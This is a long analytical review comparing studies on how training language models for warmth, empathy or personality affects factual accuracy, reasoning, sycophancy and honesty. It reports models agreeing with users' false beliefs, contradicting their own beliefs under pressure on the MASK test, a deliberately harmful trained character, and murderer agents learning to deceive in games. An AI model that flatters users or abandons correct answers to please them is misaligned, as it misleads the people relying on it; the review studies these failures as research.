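In the most informative check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations but with cold replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Across conditions, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 points below. The cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

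This is good evidence that tuning on these conversations does not by itself make a large model less accurate. According to the earlier version, GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so any facts lost or garbled in the warm rewriting would probably have been lost or garbled in the cold replies too.

The cold-trained models are an imperfect control, though, because cold training can itself change accuracy. On plain questions, it raised Llama-70b's accuracy by 7.1 points, while warm training lowered it by 4.8. More than half of the gap between the two versions therefore comes from the benefit of cold training. Concise, direct replies may help a model answer factual questions. If so, the gap overstates the harm from warmth. The control is cleaner for Qwen-32b, whose accuracy on plain questions fell by only 1.2 points after cold training, compared with 9.7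 after warm training. GPT-4o's cold version also needed a lower learning rate than its warm version, so the two differed in more than tone.

The final check replaced training with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) telling the models to be warm. The effects were smaller and less consistent than with training. Qwen-32b's accuracy fell by 4.1 points on plain questions and by 10.3 when a sad user stated a false belief. Llama-70b's accuracy rose by 4.4 points on plain questions but fell by 3.7 with the sad, mistaken user. Since a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, these losses reflect a failure to use abilities the models still had.

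### The reply: tuning without any change of tone

Shi and colleagues argue that a fair test needs a model trained on the original replies, with no rewriting. They rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and made three versions:

- **No-tone:** ChatGPT's original replies.
- **Warm:** replies rewritten with Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth prompt.
- **Adaptive:** replies whose tone depends on the subject, such as direct for mathematics, firm for correcting mistakes, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support.

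They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version: Llama-3.1-8B, the same model that Ibrahim and colleagues call Llama-8b, Qwen3-8B, and a DeepSeek-R1 model built on Qwen3-8B. They then ran 11 test sets. Three of them measure reasoning: GSM8K, LogiQA (logic puzzles with multiple-choice answers) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). These are the scores in per cent:

| Model and test | Before | No-tone | Warm | Adaptive |
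|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | 39 | 25 | 41 | 30 |
| Llama, LogiQA | 34 | 34 | 31 | 33 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 43 | 44 | 47 | 49 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 83 | 84 | 80 | 91 |
| Qwen, LogiQA | 54 | 48 | 49 | 47 |
| Qwen, HumanEval | 76 | 63 | 63 | 64 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 82 | 55 | 59 | 65 |
| DeepSeek, LogiQA | 47 | 39 | 46 | 42 |
| DeepSeek, HumanEval | 63 | 61 | 66 | 63 |
| Average | 57.9 | 50.3 | 53.6 | 53.8 |

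Fine-tuning on the original replies lowered the average reasoning score by 7.6 points, compared with 4.3 points for fine-tuning on warm replies. Llama's GSM8K score fell 14 points after training on the original replies but rose 2 after warm training. DeepSeek's GSM8K score fell 23 points after warm training and 27 after training on the original replies. Without that comparison, a researcher might have blamed warmth for the 23-point loss.

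Factual accuracy shows the same pattern. Llama's TruthfulQA score fell from 74% to 65% with both the warm and the no-tone replies. Across the ten tests that don't measure empathy, the warm model scored higher than the no-tone model in 16 of 30 comparisons, lower in 11 and the same in 3. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the decline to distribution shift, since ShareGPT consists of long conversations while the tests mostly ask one precise question.

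A language model rewrote the warm and adaptive replies but not the no-tone ones, so the no-tone control differs from them in more than tone. The rewriting may have cleaned up old ChatGPT text and made it better training material. That would explain why the warm and adaptive models averaged within 0.2 points of each other and more than 3 points above the no-tone models. A neutral rewrite by the same language model would show how much of this gap is due to tone.

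### Data that resembles the tests

If distribution shift causes the damage, training data that resembles the tests should reduce it. Shi and colleagues assembled 4,803 examples from ten sources, including the training sets of GSM8K, LogiQA and MedQA, and had GPT-4o write the answers. One version was warm throughout, while in the adaptive version the tone of each answer depended on the source of the question.

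The losses in reasoning mostly disappeared. After warm training, GSM8K scores fell by 1 point for Llama and 4 for Qwen, and stayed level for DeepSeek, which had lost 23 points with warm ShareGPT replies. After adaptive training, Llama gained 2 points, Qwen lost 3 and DeepSeek again stayed level. Adaptive training had one bad result, an 11-point fall for Llama on the coding benchmark HumanEval. The dataset contained no programming source.

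This experiment changed several things at once. It trained the models on less than a third as many examples as before, and those examples included the same kinds of questions as some of the tests. It had no neutral version for comparison, so we can't tell how much harm training for warmth did on this data.

The models trained on the new data may also have become less warm than those trained on ShareGPT. On CounselBench, where GPT-4o rates the empathy of replies to mental-health questions from 1 to 5, warm ShareGPT training raised Llama's score by 0.81 and DeepSeek's by 0.94. Warm training on the new data raised them by only 0.14 and 0.09, and lowered Qwen's by 0.39. These figures are rough because CounselBench has only 100 distinct questions. Still, the losses could be smaller partly because the models' behaviour changed less.

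The evidence that warmth itself does harm is stronger for honesty. Shi and colleagues used a version of MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, for example when a user demands an article proving that the Moon landing was a hoax. Warm training on the new data lowered the scores of all three models, by 23, 9 and 13 points. With adaptive training, the changes were −8, +20 and −6. The questions were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the style of the answers. But the adaptive answers were less warm and also included firm corrections, and either could have helped.

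### Adding emotion to the question

The GSM8K test by Ibrahim and colleagues used only plain problems, so it could not show whether warm models do worse at arithmetic when the user is upset. Shi and colleagues built a benchmark for their reply, EMOFACT, that comes closer to testing this. They took 1,664 questions from ten of their test sets and added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each one, giving 13,312 emotional versions. They tested Llama and DeepSeek before and after training them on the 4,803 examples.

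On GSM8K, emotional sentences lowered the scores of both warm models by 2 points. The adaptive Llama model lost 5 points and the adaptive DeepSeek model lost 3. The original DeepSeek model lost 6 points, while the original Llama model gained 11. These results do not consistently show that warm training makes arithmetic accuracy drop more when the user is upset.

Medical reasoning suffered more. The original Llama model's score on Medical-o1, a set of medical reasoning problems, dropped from 43% to 29%. It sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering the question. Warm and adaptive training both reduced the loss to 4 points. In this case, the extra training made the model less easily distracted by emotion.

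All six models scored 5 to 24 points higher for honesty on MASK with emotional sentences. This may not contradict the finding that sadness makes warm models less accurate, because the tasks are very different. On MASK, a model that comforts a sad user instead of writing the Moon-landing article will probably score as more honest. In the Oxford tests, a sad user asks a factual question, and the model must still give the right answer to count as accurate.

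### Why the two teams disagree

Part of the disagreement disappears when we compare the results for Llama-3.1-8B, the only model both teams trained. In the Oxford study, warm training raised its error rate on plain questions by only a quarter of a percentage point. Most of the added errors came when users were sad or mistaken. Shi and colleagues trained on ordinary ShareGPT replies and tested mostly without emotional remarks, so the Oxford results also predict that warmth would do this model little harm in those tests.

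The two teams ran their controls on different models. The cold control covers Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o, while the no-tone control covers only models of about 8 billion parameters. Chat data may reduce accuracy in small models whatever its tone, but in larger models mainly when the replies are warm.

Shi and colleagues also trained their models on about five times as many conversations in total, with twice the learning rate and a LoRA rank of 16 instead of 8. Gentler training settings often reduce forgetting in SFT, so this could be one reason their no-tone models deteriorated while the Oxford cold models did not.

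The studies also scored answers differently. Ibrahim and colleagues accepted a free-text answer if any part of it matched the correct one. Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for TruthfulQA and MedQA, and exact matching for TriviaQA, which can mark a correct answer wrong if it is worded differently. Their sycophancy test asks for opinions on philosophy, politics and language research. Llama chose the user's view 96.3% of the time before they trained it, so training it to be warm could raise that rate very little. The test is therefore weak evidence on whether warm models accept factual errors more often.

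The low GSM8K baseline is the clearest sign of a format problem. The table shows scores for Llama-3.1-8B from both teams.

| Team | Condition | GSM8K score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Original model, told to work step by step | 77.1 |
| Shi and colleagues | Original model, told to be direct and concise | 39.0 |
| Shi and colleagues | Original model, told to be very warm | 64.6 |
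| Shi and colleagues | Original model, told to be warm but strictly accurate | 33.3 |
| Shi and colleagues | After no-tone training | 25 |
| Shi and colleagues | After warm training | 41 |

The first four rows use the same weights, but their scores differ by up to 44 points. The test prompt in the reply asks for structured output with a bare number as the final answer, which may discourage the model from writing out its working. Shi and colleagues suggest that the long warmth prompt happened to help Llama organise its reasoning. A sad or angry sentence also raised the score in EMOFACT, by 12 points, though it contains no help with arithmetic.

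The 14-point fall after no-tone training is smaller than the 26-point rise from changing the prompt. The fall could therefore mean that the model wrote less working before its answer, without getting worse at arithmetic. The apparent advantage of warm training on this test is uncertain for the same reason. Repeating the comparison with step-by-step answers would be a simple way to check.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than either paper's title suggests. Training on warm replies made larger models less accurate on factual questions, and the cold control shows that tuning on the same conversations need not reduce accuracy. For small models, further training on chat data is at least as plausible a cause of lost accuracy as warmth. Neither paper reports that warm training damages mathematical reasoning more than other tuning on the same data does.

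### When should warmth and accuracy conflict?

Gradient conflict may explain why factual accuracy fell while arithmetic mostly did not, but this is an inference, because neither team measured gradients. Training on warm replies makes a model more inclined to agree with people. That should affect accuracy when the right answer contradicts the user, and make little difference when the user has stated no view.

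A toy model makes the idea precise. Let the probability of a right answer be

$$p = \sigma(a - b\,u)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, a is how strongly the model's knowledge favours the right answer, and b is its inclination to agree. The variable u is 1 if the right answer contradicts the user and 0 otherwise. With the usual loss, L = −log p, the slope with respect to b is

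$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = u\,(1 - p)$$

Warm training raises b. If u = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to b is positive, so warm training increases the loss and the two gradients conflict. If u = 0, the slope is zero and there is no conflict.

Suppose a = 2 and warm training raises b from 0.5 to 1. When the user states a false belief, the chance of a right answer drops from 82% to 73%. When the user states no belief, it stays at 88%. If the model knows the answer much better, with a = 5, a false belief from the user lowers the chance only from 98.9% to 98.2%. The largest losses should therefore occur on questions where the model is unsure and the user is wrong.

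Some of the evidence fits the explanation that warm models agree with falsehoods more readily. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the accuracy gap widened when users stated false beliefs, while GSM8K scores barely changed on plain problems. TruthfulQA and Disinfo questions often invite agreement with a falsehood even when the user states no belief, so losses on them fit this explanation too.

A tendency to agree with users doesn't explain why errors also rose on ordinary TriviaQA and MedQA questions. In one example from the earlier version, the warm GPT-4o was asked which war had the most casualties without US participation. It answered World War II, then added that the US had played a significant role in it. Nobody had suggested that answer, so agreement can't have caused the error. Warm training may have shifted the model's attention away from the content of the question, or the tuning may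 have done some general damage to the model.

A direct test would give warm and neutral models the same arithmetic problems in three forms: plain, with a sad remark, and with a wrong answer the user believes. If the inference is right, the warm model's accuracy should fall furthest below the neutral model's in the third form. Neither team has published that comparison.

### Putting accuracy first

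A developer could try to avoid the trade-off by telling a model that accuracy matters most. Shi and colleagues compared eight system prompts on Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The strongest prompts for general warmth often reduced accuracy. The prompt that Ibrahim and colleagues had used lowered Llama's TruthfulQA score from 74% to 58% and its MedQA score from 55% to 43%. GPT-4o-mini's GSM8K score fell in steps from 91.5% to 84.6% as the prompts became warmer. This is the clearest sign in either study that warmth can affect arithmetic, although the required answer format may again have contributed.

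A prompt called "Accuracy First" allowed warmth where appropriate but ruled out agreeing with false claims. It raised Llama's TruthfulQA score to 80% and its honesty score on MASK from 50% to 85%. Llama was also less warm than under the general warmth prompt, scoring 3.78 on CounselBench instead of 4.67. It scored 3.47 under the minimal prompt, which forbade emotional language. Llama therefore kept about a quarter of the empathy that the general warmth prompt added over the minimal prompt, while becoming more accurate than it was at the start. GPT-4o-mini showed a similar pattern.

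A similar trade-off appears in much stronger models. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in multi-turn conversations. It counted how often they were sycophantic and how often they withheld support or agreement that the user's situation deserved. Under an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic but rarely withheld deserved support. A prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight models, but across all 500 conversations it also made seven of the models significantly more likely to withhold deserved support.

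On a smaller set of 200 scenarios, a different accuracy prompt made three of four models colder, and a version that explicitly allowed warmth still made two colder, so the prompt's wording was not the only cause. Warmth and accuracy can thus interfere with each other in both directions, even when the models' weights stay the same.

*FIGS* also found that 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply. Ibrahim and colleagues scored only one reply to each question, so their tests would miss errors that a warm model makes once a user insists.

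## What do other ways of training empathy and personality do to reasoning?

The two teams that disagree about warmth both used SFT on rewritten replies. Other researchers have used RL to reward empathy, or trained a model to have a whole personality. Mathematics scores barely changed in the RL experiments, but the results of personality training varied with the method. Few of these studies had a control that could separate the effect of the social change from the effect of further training.

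### Rewarding empathy by RL

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated user to score empathy, because no simple program can. A language model plays the user, who has a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, this model estimates how the user would feel and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 500 scenarios such as academic stress and conflicts with other people. In half of the main runs, the trained model had to write out its thoughts before each reply.

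Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, kept the simulated conversations but replaced the reward. At each turn, a second model writes a rubric of weighted criteria for three kinds of empathy: understanding the user's situation, acknowledging their feelings, and helping them move forward. A third model scores the reply on each criterion. In a conversation about a possible break-up, the weights were 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, in that order. A reply that only comforts might score 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, for a weighted total of 0.42. If the weights were 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the same reply would earn 0.68.

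The third experiment is a single run in an appendix to *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. Shi and colleagues used the method from *PERM* (2026), which scores empathy from the viewpoints of the supporter, the person seeking support and a bystander. A judge model with 9 billion parameters gives the three scores, and their harmonic mean is the main part of the reward. This penalises a single low score more than an ordinary average would. For example, scores of 1, 1 and 0.25 have an ordinary average of 0.75 but a harmonic mean of 0.5. The judge also rates qualities such as clarity and accuracy, but it has no reference answer to check against.

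All three teams trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so their results can be compared. The table shows scores before and after training. Empathy is scored from 0 to 100 on the first two tests and from 1 to 5 on CounselBench. All other scores are percentages.

| Experiment | Empathy | Mathematics | Code | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, most empathetic version | SentientBench: 13.3 → 79.2 | MATH-500: 77.8 → 76.6 | LiveCodeBench: 26.7 → 28.0 | Not tested |
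| Huang and colleagues | SentientBench: 9.1 → 91.4 | MATH-500: 73.6 → 73.6 | LiveCodeBench: 49.1 → 51.4 | Not tested |
| Shi and colleagues | CounselBench: 3.59 → 3.92 | GSM8K: 87 → 87 | HumanEval: 45 → 49 | TriviaQA: 35 → 29 |

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained four versions of the model, using two RL algorithms, each with and without the written thoughts. All four lost between 0.4 and 2.6 points on MATH-500 and gained between 1.3 and 6.6 points on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming problems. With 500 problems and a score near 77%, each MATH-500 score has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The four losses are also not independent evidence, because they share the same starting score. If the original model had a lucky run, every trained version would appear to have got worse.

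Huang and colleagues also trained three Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. LiveCodeBench scores rose by 7.9, 5.7 and 7.5 points, bringing the average gain over all four models to 5.83 points. MATH-500 scores changed by +0.8, +1.0 and −1.6 points, averaging almost exactly zero. Scores on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose for two models and fell for two.

It is unclear why empathy training would improve programming. A general improvement in reasoning should have raised mathematics scores too. Practice at writing out thoughts doesn't explain it either, because the model with the largest code gain in the RLVER experiments was trained without writing out its thoughts. A change in how the models present their code could raise the score, but neither team examined this.

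The size of the empathy gain also matters, because a model that has hardly changed is unlikely to lose reasoning ability. In the RLVER experiments, DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing. Huang and colleagues retested an RLVER model with three other judges. Its gain on SentientBench shrank from 66 points to between 33 and 46, and its gain on EQBench3, another test of emotional intelligence, was at most 1.7 points. Huang and colleagues' own 7-billion-parameter model improved on both tests under all three judges, with no loss on MATH-500. It is therefore better evidence than the RLVER model that empathy can rise while mathematical performance stays level.

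### Why only one of the three found losses

In the run by Shi and colleagues, scores on TriviaQA and the honesty test MASK both fell by about 6 points. The other two teams reported no such losses, but all three trained the same model, so the choice of model can't explain the difference.

The choice of tests explains much more. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tested factual recall or honesty, so their models may have had the same losses without anyone noticing. Where their tests overlap, the three studies broadly agree that mathematics hardly changed and code improved a little.

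Chance could also account for part of the losses. TriviaQA had 500 questions, so a 6-point loss is about 30 answers, or roughly twice the standard error of the difference if we treat the two runs as independent. With eleven tests, one change of that size would not be surprising. MASK had only 125 questions, so a 6-point loss is about one standard error. Shi and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary, with one model, one configuration and one run.

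A difference in reward is the hardest explanation to test, because the training runs also differed in conversations, learning rates and length. None of the three teams checked replies against known facts during training, so a model could have earned more reward by becoming vaguer about facts. TriviaQA's exact matching may have added to the drop in score.

Two experiments that need fairly little compute would help. Wang and colleagues have released their trained models, so anyone could run TriviaQA and MASK on them without further training. Repeating the run by Shi and colleagues with several random seeds would show how much the scores vary by chance.

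None of the three RL experiments had a same-data control, which would use the same prompts, algorithm and number of steps but a reward without empathy, such as clarity alone. Huang and colleagues trained several models with simplified rewards, but reported only how well those models supported the user. Without a control, neither the gain in code nor the loss in factual recall can be attributed to empathy. The small effect on mathematics does fit the broader finding that RL tends to interfere less than SFT.

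### Opposite personalities from the same conversations

Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models to be high or low in each. From 10,000 everyday social scenarios, they generated pairs of replies to the same remark, one high in a trait and one low. To make the replies resemble human writing, they steered the generator with models trained on 846,304 Facebook posts labelled with the writers' trait scores.

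This design allows each trained model to be closely compared with one trained on the same scenarios but with the opposite personality. Li and colleagues used two training methods, SFT on the chosen replies and *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. They also tested simply telling the model how to behave. The table shows results for agreeableness in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Before this training and without any such instructions, the model scored 59.8 in mathematics and averaged 54.5 over five areas of reasoning and knowledge.

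| Method | Maths, agreeable | Maths, disagreeable | Average, agreeable | Average, disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 60.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 50.5 |
| SFT | 65.0 | 58.7 | 60.4 | 57.2 |
| DPO | 59.3 | 61.4 | 49.7 | 51.3 |

Li and colleagues conclude that agreeable models reason better, as psychologists have reported for people. After SFT, the agreeable model is 6.3 points ahead in mathematics. But after DPO on the same pairs of replies, the disagreeable model is 2.1 points ahead in mathematics and 1.6 points ahead on average. The effect of agreeableness on reasoning thus appears to depend on the training method, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed link between the two.

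Comparisons with the untrained model are even less reliable. It scored 53.7 on common-sense questions, while all ten SFT versions scored between 73 and 80, whether the trait was high or low. Ten different personalities are unlikely to have improved common sense by such similar amounts, so it is more likely that SFT taught the model to answer in a form the scorer could read.

Role-play alone can greatly affect a score. Instructing the model to be highly neurotic cut its mathematics score from 59.8 to 29.1, even though it could still score higher. Li and colleagues also named the trait and its level in the prompt when they tested the trained models, so those scores combine the effects of training and role-play.

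### Training a character

Companies that build assistants usually want to train a character with more than a single trait. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published an open method for this in *Open Character Training*. They write roughly ten first-person statements that describe a character. A larger model answers prompts in that character, and the smaller model learns by DPO to prefer those answers to its own. The smaller model then writes reflections on its character and conversations with itself, 12,000 texts in all, and trains on them by SFT.

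They made eleven characters and tested three for side effects: a "loving" assistant that validates feelings, a "flourishing" one that tells hard truths for the good of humanity, and a deliberately harmful one. They conclude that training had little or no effect on general ability, except in the harmful character, which is meant to give misleading advice. Most of the scores support this. Training the loving character changed MMLU scores by −2.1 points in Llama 3.1 8B, +0.3 in Qwen 2.5 7B and −1.4 in Gemma 3 4B, all within the margin of error.

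Qwen's TruthfulQA score, however, fell from 54.7% to 47.4%, with a standard error of 1.2 points on each figure. It fell almost as far, to 47.9%, with the flourishing character. Qwen's score on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, rose by more than 10 points with both characters. The two characters went through the same training pipeline, so they serve as partial controls for each other. Their similar results suggest that the pipeline, rather than warmth, caused most of both changes, though there was no neutral character to confirm this.

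These tests are also weak evidence about multi-step reasoning, because the model wrote no working and the scorer only checked which of the given options the model gave the highest probability. Maiya and colleagues did not test mathematics or code, and suggest programming problems as a next step.

### Disagreeable users and warm replies

In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang rewrote the user's side of each conversation to be blunt and sceptical, and the assistant's side to be warm and calming. The title is slightly misleading, because the model does not become disagreeable. It is trained on examples of staying warm without giving in, which reduced compliance with harmful requests compared with ordinary warmth training.

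MMLU scores fell in all four models, by 3.9 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 2.4 in a Mistral model, 2.1 in SmolLM3-3B and 1.5 in Qwen2.5-7B. Cheung and Yang had good controls for their safety results, including models trained on the same source conversations with only the assistant's side or only the user's side rewritten. But for MMLU they compared the full method only with the untrained models, so the loss could come from warmth, from the users' hostility or from further training of any kind. The training was also fairly aggressive, with five passes through the data and ten times the learning rate that Shi and colleagues used for SFT.

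Cheung and Yang also measured the angle between two directions in the models' *activations*, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text as it reads. The "warmth" direction was the difference between the average activations for emotional conversations and for neutral ones. The "compliance" direction was the same difference between harmful requests that a model had answered and those it had refused. In the original Llama model, the cosine between the two directions had an average absolute value of 0.846 over the middle layers. It was 0.029 after ordinary warmth training and 0.026 after the new method. In the other three models, it was below 0.08 from the start.

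This cosine is easy to confuse with gradient conflict. An activation direction describes how a model represents text, not how training would change its weights. A single output unit illustrates the difference. Suppose it reads activations h and gives a probability p, and the correct output t is either 0 or 1. With the usual loss, the gradient for the unit's weights is (p − t)h, so for two examples

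$$g_1 \cdot g_2 = (p_1 - t_1)(p_2 - t_2)\; h_1 \cdot h_2$$

If the activations have a cosine of 0.6 and both probabilities are 0.5, the gradients have a cosine of 0.6 when the correct outputs match and −0.6 when they differ. The same activations can therefore occur whether the tasks support each other or conflict. Cheung and Yang also averaged absolute values, which removes the sign.

The angle between the two directions did not predict safety well either. Ordinary warmth training brought it closer to a right angle in all four models, but made two of them more likely to comply with harmful requests. Cheung and Yang call this evidence exploratory, and it does not bear directly on reasoning.

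### The cost of suppressing sycophancy

If warmth makes models too ready to agree, an obvious response is to train them to hold their ground. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found that this can make models worse at changing their minds for good reasons. They separate two behaviours that look alike from outside:

- **Unsupported yielding:** the model gives a right answer, the user suggests a wrong one without any evidence, and the model switches to a wrong answer.
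- **Rational updating:** the model gives a wrong answer, receives evidence for the right one, and corrects itself.

The team measured both rates in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on questions about misconceptions, obscure facts, claims that require several linked facts, and algebra. They then used DPO to train each model to keep its correct answers under pressure.

Llama-3.1-8B shows the problem most clearly. Before training, it abandoned 91% of its right answers to the linked-fact questions under pressure. Training cut that rate by 32.9 points, but the rate at which it corrected wrong answers also fell, by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note and by 48.9 points when the user gave the same evidence as an opinion. In algebra, yielding fell by 25.9 points, while correction fell by 18.3 points with a reference note and 53.2 points with a user's opinion. The trade-off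 is not inevitable, since both behaviours improved on obscure facts. Across the four models and four kinds of question, training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases, and Ma and colleagues count a trade-off in nine of those. The other four cases were all in Qwen3-8B, which had resisted pressure well before training and yielded more afterwards.

Failing to update is itself a failure of reasoning, because the evidence is one of the premises from which the answer should follow. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. Let A be the answer that a message supports, B the model's current answer and f the message:

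$$\frac{P(A \mid f)}{P(B \mid f)} = \frac{P(f \mid A)}{P(f \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 25% and B 75%, so the odds are 1 to 3. If a reference note is 20 times as likely to appear when A is true as when B is true, the odds become 20 to 3 and A rises to 87%. A plain "are you sure?" is about equally likely in both cases, so A should stay near 25%. A model that has learned to ignore both messages responds correctly to the question but wrongly keeps A at 25% after the note. In longer problems, where a later step often reveals an earlier mistake, ignoring new evidence could also make the final answer wrong, although Ma and colleagues did not test this.

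The training also affected some first answers, before any pushback. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by 5.7 points in algebra and 7.1 points on the linked-fact questions, but rose on the other two kinds of question. Algebra accuracy also fell in two of the other three models.

Ma and colleagues had no neutral control, such as DPO on the same questions with pairs unrelated to pressure. Their closest comparison is a model trained on both behaviours at once. In Llama-3.1-8B, this joint training reduced yielding on the linked-fact questions by 26.4 points, increased updating by 0.9 points with a note and 9.7 with a user's opinion, and raised first-answer accuracy by 2.6 points. The large losses in updating therefore came from training only one side of the behaviour, not from DPO itself. Joint training was less successful elsewhere, and failed to improve both behaviours together in 7 of the 16 cases.

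To explain the trade-off, Ma and colleagues looked for the parts of each model that drive the two behaviours. On the misconception questions, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons that most influenced yielding were also among the 50 that most influenced updating. The corresponding activation directions had a cosine of around 0.6. They take these results as a sign that the behaviours share machinery. But they measured both behaviours against a run in which the user sent no second message, so neurons that respond to any follow-up would appear on both lists. Comparing pressure with a neutral follow-up, such as a request to repeat the answer, would show how much of the overlap is specific to changing an answer.

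The test of updating has a similar gap, because the evidence always supported the right answer. In algebra, the evidence was a complete worked solution that a model could copy. A model that believed every note would get a perfect score, so some of the measured decline could come from models becoming less gullible. Adding notes with plausible but false evidence would distinguish a model that weighs what it reads from one that accepts it.

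## When does practice in social interaction improve reasoning?

In several experiments, models got better at mathematics after practising social skills in games or dialogues. It is less clear whether the social part of the training caused the improvement.

### Learning from murder mysteries

Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on murder-mystery games. Each model plays a character, talks to the others, gathers clues and votes on who committed the murder. The murderer wins by escaping the vote, and the villagers win by choosing the right culprit. The training has four steps:

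1. Record 100 games.
2. Label every action with the final result of the player who took it. A pointless question counts as good if the player who asked it went on to win.
3. Balance the two sides. If one murderer beats four villagers, keep the murderer's actions and those of one villager chosen at random.
4. Make winners' actions more likely and losers' actions less likely.

The last step compares the model with a frozen copy of itself. For an action o in situation s, the comparison is

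$$r = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(o|s)}{\pi_{ref}(o|s)}$$

so r is positive if training has made the action more likely. A winning action contributes a term proportional to σ(β(r − z₀)), and a losing action contributes one proportional to σ(β(z₀ − r)). Here σ is the logistic function, z₀ is a reference point and β sets the steepness. Both terms grow as the model learns the right lesson. Cai and colleagues write that training minimises them, which would make winning actions less likely, so this is presumably a sign error.

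In the simple games, players received their whole script at once and the story took place in a realistic world. In the complex games, the script arrived in parts and the world was fictional. After complex games, and with prompts that asked for step-by-step working, the Qwen model's score rose from 37.4% to 42.6% on MATH-500 and from 55.4% to 59.4% on GSM8K. Gains in mathematics and instruction following were typically 2.5 to 3.3 points, while MMLU scores improved only slightly. Complex games helped more than simple ones, and performance improved most on problems of medium difficulty.

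SFT on the winners' actions alone gave lower mathematics scores than MARO, and in simple games it reduced the quality of the model's interactions from 51.3 to 48.0. Cai and colleagues suggest that SFT fails because it never shows the model what to avoid. But MARO also had an especially clear advantage in mathematics over MAKTO, an earlier method that learns from both wins and losses. MAKTO improved most social scores in the simple games, so getting better at the game is not enough to get better at mathematics.

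The low starting scores are a reason for caution. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured 92.0% on GSM8K for the same Qwen model with no extra training, using a prompt chosen to bring out its best performance. The MARO model was still 33 points below that after training. A gain of four or five points could therefore come from answers that were easier for the scorer to parse. The mathematics results also cover only Qwen, since the tests on Llama measured social performance.

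The game results cast doubt on the idea that the model became better at deduction. Before training, villagers won 40.7% of simple games and 58.1% of complex ones. When both sides had been trained, they won 29.4% and 40.8%. Cai and colleagues attribute the drop to murderers learning to deceive, but trained villagers did about as badly against an untrained murderer, winning 25.6% and 42.7%. Training had made the villagers worse at finding the culprit, which is the part of the game most like solving a problem.

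### Playing against a copy of itself

The evidence from competitive games is stronger. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model by having it play noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker (a three-card game) against itself. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move. It received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and RL updated all its weights. Its opponent improved at the same pace, so the games stayed evenly matched. Throughout training, the model won 51 to 52% of games against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier.

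One complication is that some roles are easier to win. Suppose the first player wins 60% of games and loses 40%. The average reward is then 0.2 for the first player and −0.2 for the second, and a single average over both players is zero. Liu and colleagues subtract a separate running average b for each game G and role p:

$$A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

A win now counts as 0.8 for the first player and 1.2 for the second. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its average score on reasoning tests dropped from 44% to 40%.

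The main results are averages over eight tests, six of them in mathematics. For comparison, the team ran supervised fine-tuning on 25,000 games played by a 32-billion-parameter model.

| Model | Before | SFT on expert games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
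| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, not yet trained to act as assistants, and they gained 8 to 10.5 points from self-play. The last two had already been through post-training and gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. A developer who wants to improve a finished assistant should expect gains closer to the smaller figures.

Part of the large gains may come from learning to produce a usable answer. Against a Gemini model, an untrained base model won 17.5% of its games of noughts and crosses, while a program that moved at random won 24.5%. Doing worse than chance suggests that the base model often failed to give a legal move. SFT on expert games could also teach a model to give legal moves, which may be why it produced more than half of the improvement in the two Qwen models.

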